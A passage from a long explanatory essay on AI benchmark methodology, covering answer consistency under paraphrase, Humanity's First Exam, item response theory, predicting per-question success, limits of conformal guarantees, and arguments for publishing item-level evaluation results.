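GPT-3.5 was right on 9.1% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording, so at most 9.1% can have changed from right to something else. Its most common result was right on 6.8%, so at most 6.8% can have changed to right. These add up to 15.9%, but the result changed on 21.8%, so on at least 5.9% of the questions GPT-3.5 switched between a wrong answer and no answer. The true share is probably much higher, because it would be 5.9% only if GPT-3.5 kept none of its right answers.

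By the same calculation, at most 1.7% of the SimpleQA questions can have gained or lost a right answer for Qwen-3 1.7B, so at least 20.1 of the 21.8 points are switches between being wrong and abstaining. The abstract of *Same Question, Different Answers* describes models that alternate between correct and incorrect answers, but this model rarely did so here.

These switches between a confident wrong answer and an admission of ignorance still matter to users, since the wrong answer does more harm. Mean accuracy doesn't reflect them because both responses score zero. But they don't show that the model can answer correctly under one wording and not under another.

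Two other measures from the study, which count only right answers, are better evidence for that claim. The first is the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording, and the second is the share it gets right in every wording. They are like pass@k and pass^k, but with reworded questions instead of repeated ones. The first share was in some cases about 30 points higher than accuracy on the original wording, and the second was well below it. Faghih and colleagues interpret the first share as knowledge that a model has but can't always retrieve. Some of it will be lucky guesses, however, and like pass@k it can only go up as the tester adds more versions.

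The same question about labels affects the study's proposed remedy, in which the model paraphrases a question before answering it. On part of SimpleQA, this raised the share of right answers for six of seven models. GPT-3.5's share rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it abstained much less often. Its accuracy on the questions it tried to answer fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4o was the exception, with its share of right answers falling from 20.9% to 18.4%. However, it abstained more often, and its accuracy on the questions it tried to answer rose from 45% to 49%. Whether the method helped either model depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention.

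### Paraphrases that change the question

A paraphrase can accidentally change the question, in which case a different answer is appropriate. Annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and, depending on the benchmark, agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that both versions asked exactly the same thing. That is a good result for automatic paraphrasing, but even a few per cent of bad paraphrases can considerably distort a measure that counts a set as inconsistent if it contains any disagreement.

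If 4% of paraphrases are faulty and each question has five, about 18% of questions will have at least one faulty paraphrase. GPT-4.1 gave conflicting results on only 15% of the GSM8K questions, so faulty paraphrases could in principle account for most of those conflicts.

The averages on GSM8K fit this explanation fairly well. All 13 models had lower mean accuracy over all the wordings than on the original wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 points, and the strong models lost about as much as the weak ones. This would be expected if a small share of the paraphrases had lost a number or a condition that the problem needs. GPT-4.1's mean fell from 94.0% to 89.7%, but its most common result was right on 93.6% of the questions, since one faulty version is unlikely to change the most common result. If GPT-4.1 had simply memorised the original problems, its most common result should have been right less often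 too.

Faulty paraphrases can't explain all the conflicting results. All the models saw the same versions, yet the smallest Qwen model gave conflicting results on 48% of the GSM8K questions, three times as many as GPT-4.1. Most of that difference must come from the models. Faghih and colleagues also repeated the validation with several judges and stricter criteria, and their conclusions didn't change. There is therefore strong evidence that the weaker models are unstable, but the strongest models' true rate of conflicting results on GSM8K could be well below 15%.

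### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests current models by both repeating and rewording questions. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy. One shows a picture of several coffee mugs and asks how many mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

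The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original, called the seed, and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the same logic. The right answer can differ between members of a family, so a family is closer to a contrast set than to a set of paraphrases.

The main score is family pass^4. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. The researchers ran each prompt six times. If they used the earlier formula for pass^k and multiplied the results for the four prompts, one wrong answer among a family's 24 would cut its score from 1 to 1/3.

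The five best of the eighteen models tested answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on family pass^4. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on family pass^4, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

A fall from about 97% to 86% is much smaller than it would be if errors were scattered at random. With independent errors and 97% accuracy, a model would get 16 right answers in a row only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The same calculation gives 70% for Astra, which actually got all 16 right in 92.4% of families. The errors must therefore be concentrated in relatively few families. If all of Astra's errors fell in the 7.6% of families that it failed (about ten of 136), it would be wrong on roughly 29% of its tries in those families.

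The five best models are thus closer to Model B than to Model A. However, Model B never succeeds on its bad questions, while these five models scored 100% on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. A user who saw one of their successes would have no reason to expect the failures.

The concentration also affects what we can conclude about longer jobs. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most tasks that have many steps. If the steps are independent, the mean accuracy is enough to calculate when this happens, and a model with 97% accuracy fails most tasks of 23 or more steps. But if a job repeats one kind of step, such as counting the objects in each of 23 photographs, the model may succeed nearly every time or almost never, depending on whether that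 step belongs to one of the bad families.

The bad families have visual perception in common. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to it. Misjudged positions, directions or paths account for 31% of all errors and miscounted objects for 23%, according to Rojas. Visual errors are common partly because 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image, but even per prompt, the models made at least about twice as many errors on images as on text. More reasoning time also helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text and symbols.

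### How the easy questions were chosen

The exam doesn't measure how often models fail on simple questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. A random sample of equally simple questions would produce fewer failures, perhaps far fewer.

The filter is milder than the one behind the Last Translation Benchmark, which required eight of ten systems to fail. Here, one wrong answer in 20 was enough for a question to be selected. Even a question that all five models got right 99% of the time would have an 18% chance of being selected, so some of the seeds are probably there because of one unlucky answer. The five models used as a filter, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the ones at the top of the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra was not among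 the five, so its failures show that some of the older models' weaknesses have lasted.

Prompt selection also distorts the comparison between the two scores less than it distorts either score alone. The 97% and the 86% come from the same prompts, so selection alone can't explain why a model that is nearly always right on one try is less often right on every try.

It is harder to say what score to expect from a careful person. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but that their average accuracy was 90.8%, lower than the best models' accuracy on the full set. If people's errors were independent, 90.8% accuracy would give them a family pass^4 of about 21%. Their errors are surely not independent either, since someone who misreads a neon sign once may look more carefully the next time. But requiring 16 right answers in a row is a strict standard,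 and a model that falls short of it on easy questions isn't necessarily less reliable than the person it would replace.

The size of the drop also depends on how many right answers the test requires. For the same models, requiring 8 instead of 16 would have produced a smaller drop, and requiring 32 a larger one, so the figures are most useful for comparing models on the same test.

### Rankings mostly survive rewording

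Instability in single answers may not matter to the many people who use a benchmark only to find out which model is better. Lunardi and colleagues (2025) found that paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered models' scores significantly but left their ranking largely intact. If rewording lowers every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

The paraphrase data from Faghih and colleagues include 13 models on TruthfulQA, which make 78 pairs. Ranking the models by their average accuracy over all wordings, instead of their accuracy on the original wording, reverses only one pair, two Llama models that were 2 points apart. On GSM8K, the same change moves GPT-4.1 from joint fourth place to first, but the top five models were all within a point of one another on the original wording. The researchers conclude that accuracy on the original wording is a sound basis for comparing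 models overall.

Some of the earlier studies they cite are less reassuring. Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to a benchmark can reorder a leaderboard, and Sclar and colleagues found that trivial changes to a prompt's format could move accuracy by up to 76 points. A change that large affects some models more than others, so it could easily change their ranking. Format changes, such as different punctuation around the answer options, may be riskier than paraphrases because they can interfere with how a model recognises the task.

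A stable ranking by mean accuracy also doesn't show which model is more reliable, or that the same questions stay hard under every prompt. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam are within about 2 points of one another on a single try, but their family pass^4 scores range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Much of that spread is arithmetic, because raising two nearby accuracies to the 16th power widens the gap between them. If errors were independent, 96% and 98% would become 52% and 72%. Still, Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest of the five on family pass^4, failed about two and a half times as many families as GPT-6.2 Astra, although their single-try scores were nearly equal.

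## Predicting success on a single instance

Asking a model the same question many times shows how often it gets the answer right, but only if somebody already knows the answer. People who ask a model a new question usually don't know the answer. They would like to know beforehand whether the model is likely to get it right, so that they can ask an expert instead if it isn't.

Mean accuracy assigns every question the same probability of success. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that this figure hardly helps predict whether the model will solve an individual AIME problem, even one that is obviously very easy or very hard. A useful prediction would give each problem its own probability of success (*p* in the notation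 of pass^k) before the model tries it.

### Item response theory

Designers of school and university exams have worked on a similar problem since the 1950s. Their solution, item response theory, puts test-takers and questions on one scale. The version with two parameters per item gives each test-taker an ability θ, and each item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The probability of a right answer is then

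P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A model with ability θ = 1 has a 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) chance of success, or about 82%, on an item with difficulty *b* = 0 and discrimination *a* = 1.5. At the same discrimination, its chance falls to 50% at *b* = 1, where difficulty equals ability, and to about 18% at *b* = 2. Discrimination controls how quickly the chance falls as items get harder. With *a* = 0.5, the same model would have about a 62% chance at *b* = 0 and a 38% chance at *b* = 2.

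These numbers can't be observed directly, so researchers estimate them from a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 for right or wrong. A program finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain the table, assuming that a model's answers are independent of one another once its ability and the items' parameters are known. An item that only the strongest models get right gets a high difficulty. If strong models do no better on an item than weak ones, it gets a low discrimination, often because its label is wrong. Once the items' parameters are estimated, the program can estimate a new model's θ from its answers to only some of the items, and the formula then predicts its success on the rest.

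These predictions can be badly wrong if a single number doesn't describe the model's ability well. Suppose a test is half law and half physics questions, all equally difficult, and a model gets 90% of the law questions and 50% of the physics questions right. The formula will give it about a 70% chance of answering each question correctly.

The formula also implies that a model with a higher θ has a better chance on every item. Zhong and colleagues found that this isn't true of BERT-Large and BERT-Mini, and Cacioli's Qwen models got better at physics and worse at law in one update. The estimate of θ depends only on the total discrimination of the items a model got right. If all the items discriminate equally, a model that solves only the easy half of a test gets the same ability estimate as one that solves only the hard half, even though the formula predicts the first model's results fairly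 well and the second's very badly.

One remedy is to give each model several abilities, but this requires estimating many more numbers from the same table. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) reports that both this approach and fitting a single ability across six benchmarks worked less well than fitting a separate ability for each benchmark.

### Choosing items to suit the model

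Hofmann and colleagues used item response theory to test language models with fewer questions. An item's information about a model's ability is *a*² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of getting the item right. For the model with θ = 1, an item with *a* = 1.5 provides 0.56 units of information at *b* = 1 but only 0.02 at *b* = 4, because the model will almost certainly fail the harder item.

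Fluid Benchmarking estimates the model's ability after each answer, then picks the unused item that is most informative at that ability level. Weak models therefore get easier questions than strong ones. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same rule to safety tests.

The researchers estimated the item parameters from the results of 102 models on a public leaderboard. They tested versions of six other models, saved at different stages of training. To check whether the scores applied beyond one benchmark, they used each version's rank on one test to predict its rank on another test of the same skill. With ten random questions per benchmark, predictions based on ordinary accuracy were off by 20.0 places on average, compared with 10.1 for Fluid Benchmarking. With 500 questions, the errors were 9.1 and 8.3 places, so the method helps most when there are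 few questions.

With 500 questions, choosing them adaptively also roughly halved the fluctuation in scores from one stage of training to the next, while using item response theory on a random set didn't reduce it. The adaptive method avoids faulty questions, because their discrimination tends to be low. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

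This is an efficient way to measure a model, but it can't predict success on a question that no model has tried, because such a question has no estimated difficulty. It also can't predict which of the items that all 102 models failed would be harder for a stronger model, because it gives them all the same maximum difficulty. The parameters also depend on which models were in the table, and Zhou and colleagues note that the population of AI models changes much faster than that of human test-takers.

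For some puzzles, a designer can calculate the difficulty in advance. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses sequences that the model must continue, such as a list of Mediterranean countries going clockwise from Italy. The difficulty of an item depends on how improbable the best available description of the pattern is under a small language model, and on how many tokens it takes to carry out that description. This measure correlated at −0.79 with the performance of twelve models. But the designer can calculate it only by starting from the solution, which a person with a real question doesn't have.

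### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues instead estimate difficulty from the question itself. They wrote 18 scales for the demands of a question, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or working out what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", with a written description and three examples for every level. One scale measures volume, since a question with ten easy sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one. A nineteenth number is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

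GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample, and the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and their consensus ratings averaged 0.86 across the scales.

The researchers gave these questions to 15 language models and estimated each model's ability on each scale. They defined ability as the level at which the model succeeds half the time, counting only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Unlike θ in item response theory, this number doesn't depend on how other models did. Adding more level-5 questions would lower the model's mean accuracy but leave its ability about the same.

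The ratings can also explain a failure. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low.

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, to predict each language model's probability of success from the 19 numbers. They compared it with two predictors that use the question's text, a random forest using word embeddings and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for the task. The table shows each predictor's AUC for telling successes from failures, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The averages give more weight to the more accurate language models.

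| Questions used for testing | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings predicted success no better than the fine-tuned model, although training took seconds per language model instead of 300 hours. They had an advantage on unfamiliar tasks. The word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, and their AUC for GPT-4o was only 0.40. The embedding-based predictor had probably learned which subjects were easy in the training benchmarks, and the same subjects were not reliably easy in the new ones.

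The demand ratings were also better calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities were closer to the actual success rates, with an average gap of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on unfamiliar benchmarks. But good calibration isn't enough, because a predictor that gave DeepSeek-R1 a 79.8% chance of solving each AIME problem would be perfectly calibrated on AIME without being able to tell an easy problem from a hard one.

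Some of the 0.84 probably comes from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones, since the questions range from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. The predictions may be less useful for comparing two questions of the same kind. They were also weaker for reasoning models on unfamiliar benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, the AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions and expect a wider range to help, but they haven't tested this.

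Asking the model to judge its own chances is simpler but less dependable. In *RPRA* (2026), language models predicted, before answering, how a judge would grade their answers. The accuracy of these predictions varied greatly between datasets. Reasoning models often did better, while the smaller models typically did no better than guessing. In a study cited in *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), people were only marginally better than chance at predicting which questions GPT-4 would get right.

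### Answering fewer questions to make fewer errors

A prediction is useful only if somebody can act on it. In selective answering, for example, doubtful questions are sent to a person or another model, so the remaining questions should have a lower error rate.

Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right. A predictor ranks the questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly, and the model answers only the top-ranked ones.

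| Questions answered | Errors | Error rate | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 0 |
| 800 | 140 | 17.5% | 90 |
| 600 | 64 | 10.7% | 214 |
| 400 | 24 | 6% | 374 |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 554 |

To lower the error rate to 6%, the model has to leave 600 questions unanswered, including 374 it would have got right. If the predictor ranked the questions at random, the error rate would stay at about 25% however few the model answered. The right balance depends on how serious a mistake would be. A hospital might accept the trade-off in the fourth row, but the first row is probably fine for a quiz app.

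PredictaBoard scores a language model together with a predictor of its errors, because a predictor scored alone could get a perfect score on a model that always fails. Pacchiardi and colleagues measure the largest share of questions a pair can answer while keeping the error rate below 5%, 10% or 20%. In the table above, the pair could answer at least 800 of the 1,000 questions at the 20% limit but fewer than 600 at the 10% limit.

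A less accurate model can score better on this measure. The researchers describe a driving system that always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, and another that makes fewer mistakes overall but at random. The first is safer because the driver knows when to take over.

Predictors in PredictaBoard may not use the model's answer. This rules out measures like the average word probability that exposed many hallucinated translations, which is available only once the model has produced a translation. But it lets users avoid running the model on questions it is likely to get wrong, and a persuasive wrong answer can't affect the prediction.

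The researchers combined 41 language models with 12 simple predictors, making 492 pairs. They trained the predictors on each model's results on part of MMLU-Pro and tested them on another part. Most were only slightly better or worse than chance, and the best few had an AUC near 0.7. (The predictor in the table above would have an AUC of about 0.79.) The most accurate language model got 75% of the questions right, so the best pairs could answer a fair share of them at the 20% limit. That share fell sharply at 10%, and was close to zero for every pair at limits below 5%.

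The ranking of the pairs also changed with the limit, so the best pair for a quiz app might not be the best for a hospital. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that the predictors hadn't seen in training, and different pairs ranked highest there.

These predictors were deliberately basic, so their results don't show how well a better one could do. None of them used the language model's internal values, although PredictaBoard allows this. Zhou and colleagues' higher figures aren't directly comparable because their questions varied much more in difficulty.

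The error rate on the accepted questions needs to be interpreted as carefully as any other average. The 2% in the last row of the table is based on only four errors, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.8% to 5%. A low error rate can also conceal a subgroup of accepted inputs on which the model often fails. If a predictor rated X-rays of undrained collapsed lungs as easy, the model would go on missing them, and the low overall error rate might make doctors less likely to check.

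### How stable an item's difficulty is

All these predictors learn from records of which questions a model got right, and those records depend partly on how the tester asked the questions. To measure how much, Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, gave 15 small open models 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test. They tested every model on every question in 32 configurations, combining four wordings of the instructions, four orders of the answer options, and either two worked examples or none.

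For each model, they calculated the reliability of an item's difficulty. This is the share of the variation between items that reflects lasting differences in difficulty rather than the effects of a particular configuration:

reliability = (variance of true difficulty) / (variance of true difficulty + variance of noise)

With a single configuration, reliability was at most 0.65 for every model on ARC-Easy, and at most 0.62 on three other benchmarks. At 0.65, about a third of the apparent differences in difficulty would not carry over to another configuration. Even perfect predictions of each item's true difficulty would correlate at only √0.65, or about 0.81, with the results from one configuration. Some of the errors attributed to predictors may therefore come from noise in the records used to score them.

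Averaging over several configurations helps a lot. If one configuration has reliability *r*, the average of *K* configurations has reliability

*Kr* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

so four configurations would raise 0.65 to 0.88. On the three other benchmarks, Li and Ni compared 11 models, which gives 33 combinations of model and benchmark. In 24 of these, reliability with one configuration was at least 0.2, and averaging all 32 raised it to at least 0.91. In the other nine, a single configuration revealed very little about which items were hard for the model.

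These models have at most 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more stable. Difficulty estimates from item response theory may also be more reliable than these, because they combine the answers of many models. But if every model saw the same wording, any effect the wording had on all of them would remain in the estimates.

Averaging across prompt formats can also mislead. Llama 3.2 3B got 88.5% of ARC-Easy right with no worked examples but only 67.7% with two written into the prompt. When Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns in the conversation, the drop disappeared. A predictor trained on the results without examples would greatly overestimate accuracy when the examples are written into the prompt, and one trained on the average would be wrong for both formats. The prediction has to be for the format people will use.

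### Why nobody can guarantee every prediction

A guarantee requires more than a good prediction. For example, a method might guarantee that 95% of its stated ranges contain the true outcome, whatever the data are like. Such guarantees are possible on average over all inputs but not for each input separately.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who tells a patient that a drug will lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 units. A method called split conformal prediction can guarantee that such ranges are right for 95% of patients on average. Suppose the doctor has a program that predicts the drug's effect, and tests it on 99 patients whose data weren't used to build it. The doctor ranks the 99 errors by size and takes the 95th smallest, say 2.5 units. Each new patient's range is then the program's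 prediction plus or minus 2.5 units.

This works because a new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and so has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95. The only assumption is that the new patient comes from the same source as the earlier ones. The method works even if the program is bad, though the ranges will then be wide. But the 95% is an average over patients. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if these patients were rare and the ranges were right more often for everyone else.

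No useful method can guarantee that its ranges will contain the true outcome 95% of the time for each patient, given their age, history and symptoms. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving this. The proof assumes that the data are independent draws from one source, that the guarantee must hold whatever that source is like, and that no exact combination of characteristics has a positive probability, so no two patients are identical. Under these conditions, the ranges must be infinitely long on average for almost every patient. Because no earlier patient was exactly like the new one, the data can't rule out that people exactly like this respond quite differently from everyone similar, and a guaranteed range has to allow for that.

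Barber and colleagues then proved that a weaker guarantee is almost as hard to achieve. Suppose the ranges must be right 95% of the time in every possible subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude solution is to make them right 99.5% of the time overall, because even if all the errors fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 0.5/10, or 5%, of its members. This usually makes the ranges much wider, but the researchers showed that no method can do much better. For subgroups as small as 1%, the ranges would have to be right 99.95% of the time overall.

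The promise becomes practical if the tester names a limited set of subgroups in advance, such as age bands, and has enough data for each. The method can then set a separate margin for each subgroup. As with worst-group accuracy, this doesn't protect subgroups the tester didn't name.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied outcomes with only two values, which include right and wrong answers. Here the aim is an interval for the model's chance of success on each input. Barber required the intervals to contain the true chance for 95% of inputs on average, again with no assumptions about the source and no repeated inputs. Even then, more data can't make the intervals arbitrarily short. If a model has the same chance of success on every input, and *q* is the smaller of its chances of success and failure, the average length of the intervals must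 be at least

1 − 0.05 / (2*q*)

whenever *q* is at least 0.05. For Model A from the earlier comparison, which has a 95% chance on every question, the intervals must average at least 50 percentage points. At an 80% chance, they must average at least 87.5 points.

The reason is that when a tester asks each question only once and assumes nothing about which questions are similar, the results can't distinguish Models A and B, or many other models with the same accuracy. The intervals therefore have to allow for all of them. Barber's result covers only data with one outcome per input, so it doesn't rule out shorter intervals when a tester asks each question several times.

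A predictor can still be right about most inputs under these theorems. The theorems also don't apply to a prompt that users send repeatedly in the same words, since a tester can measure the success rate on that prompt directly. For new prompts, a guarantee needs an assumption, usually that similar inputs have similar chances of success. Predictors based on embeddings or demand ratings also rely on some version of this assumption. It is risky for language models, since just rewording a question can change the result.

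## Publishing results for every test item

Most methods for finding the failures behind a good average require a model's result on each test item. A paired test requires both models' results on each item, item response theory requires a table of results for many models across the items, and worst-group accuracy requires each item's result and subgroup. The developer has this information after running a test, but if it publishes only the mean, nobody else can recover it.

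Outsiders can run the test again if they can get the questions and the model is still available. NIST, the US standards agency, ran 22 leading models on three popular benchmarks, which let it estimate how difficult each item was. Few others can afford to do this often. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected existing results from more than 2,000 benchmarks and estimated that repeating the runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without the more expensive tests of agents.

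A second run may also give different results. LLaMA 65B, an early open model, has published MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% because two testers used different evaluation software. Someone whose rerun scores 48.8% can study its failures, but many of them won't have occurred in the run that scored 63.7%.

### The case for releasing every result

Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They ask researchers to break down performance by the problem features they expect to matter. They ask benchmark designers to vary those features systematically and label every instance with them. They also want researchers to release the labelled instances, with each system's result on each one.

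Breaking results down by category helps to find failures that a benchmark's designers planned to test for, while results for every item can also help to find failures that nobody anticipated. One benchmark of spatial reasoning was designed to compare performance across concepts, and AI systems did much worse on "boundary" than on "top" or "bottom". Nobody had planned to test whether an image classifier recognised ships and horses by their backgrounds, or by watermarks naming the source of the photograph, but researchers discovered that it did by studying its behaviour on individual images.

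Researchers had little incentive to do the extra work of publishing results for every test item. Conference papers have strict page limits, and many researchers feared that others would find flaws in their systems or publish a follow-up first. Burnell and colleagues suggested that funders and journals require the release of full results, and that each set of results have an identifier so others can cite it.

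Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, argue that such releases should be the default whenever they are legal and ethical. Their proposed record for each item contains:

- the original question, its reference answer and the version of the benchmark
- the exact input that the model received
- the model and its settings
- the model's full response
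- every score for that response, with the scoring method

The exact input matters because testers often add instructions or worked examples to the original question, and these additions can change the score a lot, as they did for Llama 3.2 3B on ARC-Easy.

To show that this is practical, Jiang and colleagues built OpenEval, an archive with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

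### Two things that the scores concealed

One of the datasets in OpenEval comes from bAbI, a collection of simple reasoning tasks. In a typical item, wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, and the model has to work out what Emily is afraid of. Jiang and colleagues grouped the items by which models tended to get them right. If the task measured only deduction, the answer to an item shouldn't affect its group. But 326 of the 332 items with the answer "wolf" fell into one group, and all 240 with the answer "sheep" fell into another. Nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" items fell into the third group.

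The models' scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animal each model tends to name. A model that always answered "wolf" would get nearly a third of these items right, about the same score as a model that made the correct deduction a third of the time.

The researchers also examined MMLU-Pro, where the main differences between models seemed to depend more on the kind of reasoning an item required than on its subject. If so, reporting scores by subject, such as physics or psychology, could miss some of the models' weaknesses. This evidence is weaker because GPT-5 suggested the descriptions of the kinds of reasoning and the researchers then revised them.

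*Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* shows why the responses themselves are worth keeping. The researchers collected 2,550 outputs from three Qwen and two DeepSeek models on competition mathematics (MATH) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). On the mathematics problems, they first limited each response to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model that reached the limit before answering scored zero, the same score as for a wrong answer.

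| Mathematics, 2,048-token limit | Outputs | Marked wrong | Cut off with no answer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 450 | 77 | 49 | 28 |
| DeepSeek | 300 | 75 | 5 | 70 |

Nearly two-thirds of Qwen's failures were cut-off responses, compared with one in fifteen of DeepSeek's. Raising the token limit might fix these failures, but it won't fix responses that finished with a wrong answer. When the researchers raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, none of DeepSeek's responses was cut off, and three of the five that had previously been cut off were now right. They didn't try the higher limit with Qwen on these problems. Qwen's accuracy was 82.9%, and it would have been 93.8% if all 49 of its cut-off responses had ended in the right answer. No response to the science questions was cut off, even at the lower limit.

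Many of the "other failures" were correct answers that a program using fixed rules had marked wrong. The researchers asked three language models to recheck 164 mathematics answers that the program had rejected, 70 of them from DeepSeek's run at the higher limit. All three models accepted 118 of the 164 as correct. At the lower limit, these corrections moved DeepSeek from 7.9 points behind Qwen to 6.9 points ahead.

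The judges checked a smaller share of Qwen's failures, but most of the unchecked ones were cut-off responses with no answer to check. Only four others were unchecked, and DeepSeek would still lead by 6 points if all four were right. It is less certain whether the judges were correct, since language models can make the same mistakes as each other.

An outsider can't settle this from the released records. The researchers published the judges' votes on all 164 answers, but not the questions or the answers. For Qwen's mathematics run, they kept only the final answers and a hash of each full response, which is a short code calculated from its text. A hash can confirm that a response hasn't changed, but nobody can recover the response from it.

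### A common format

Even when testers release item results, they use incompatible formats. Every Eval Ever, by Batzner and colleagues, describes a common format and a public database of the same name. Each record contains the source of the result, the model, its settings and the scores. A second file can hold the prompt, response and score for every test item, but it is optional, so results can enter the database as averages alone. By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 average scores. Programs convert the output of three widely used evaluation tools into the format.

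Batzner and colleagues used the format to check whether they could reproduce published results. They reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a collection whose developers release results for every item, and compared the scores item by item. On one reasoning benchmark, the official responses from the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero. In the new run, Pythia wrote real answers and scored low but above zero. On another benchmark, the two runs followed the same recipe but had no items in common, because a data-processing tool had changed the order of the rows. Anyone comparing only the averages might have attributed both differences to the model.

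### What official bodies advise

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government bodies that test AI. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises independent evaluators that summary statistics such as mean accuracy are "insufficient on their own". It also advises them to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and of any LLM judge's decisions, along with the model version, provider and settings. It does not advise them to publish these logs.

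*What information should AI evaluators share?*, the contribution from Canada's industry department (ISED) to the network's series on good practice, recommends as much transparency as possible by default. At a minimum, evaluators should publish the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. This minimum doesn't include results for individual items. ISED also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer, who may need every detail of a weakness to fix it.

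### What developers publish

Leading developers report their tests in system cards, documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, about 40 of them on capabilities. Its table of contents lists results by benchmark and has no entry for results on individual items. The two appendices contain interview questions about the model's welfare and a blocklist for one benchmark.

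Anthropic generally takes its figures for competitors' models from the competitors' publications or from public leaderboards. Unless those sources include results for each test item, even Anthropic can't do a paired test of its model against a competitor's without running the competitor's model on the test set.

Readers of a system card also rely on the developer to explain what a score means. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. This affects how much readers can infer from a good score about new situations, and they could not have worked it out from the score itself.

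A wider audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), found that most published results lack much more basic information. It examined about 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing from 96.5% of them, and the maximum response length, which made such a difference to Qwen, was missing from 95.6%.

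Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than outside testers did. Across 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both had reported results, the outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' contained none. The true gaps could be smaller, because some settings may appear in documents that the audit's software didn't process. But the software drew on Every Eval Ever, whose creators also describe data on individual examples as rare.

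Outside checks are rare too. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. With item records, readers could often see why the scores differed.

### Leaked questions and other costs

The most serious objection is that published test questions end up in the training data for new models, which can then score well from memory. Releasing responses could make this worse, because the files would contain worked solutions from many models.

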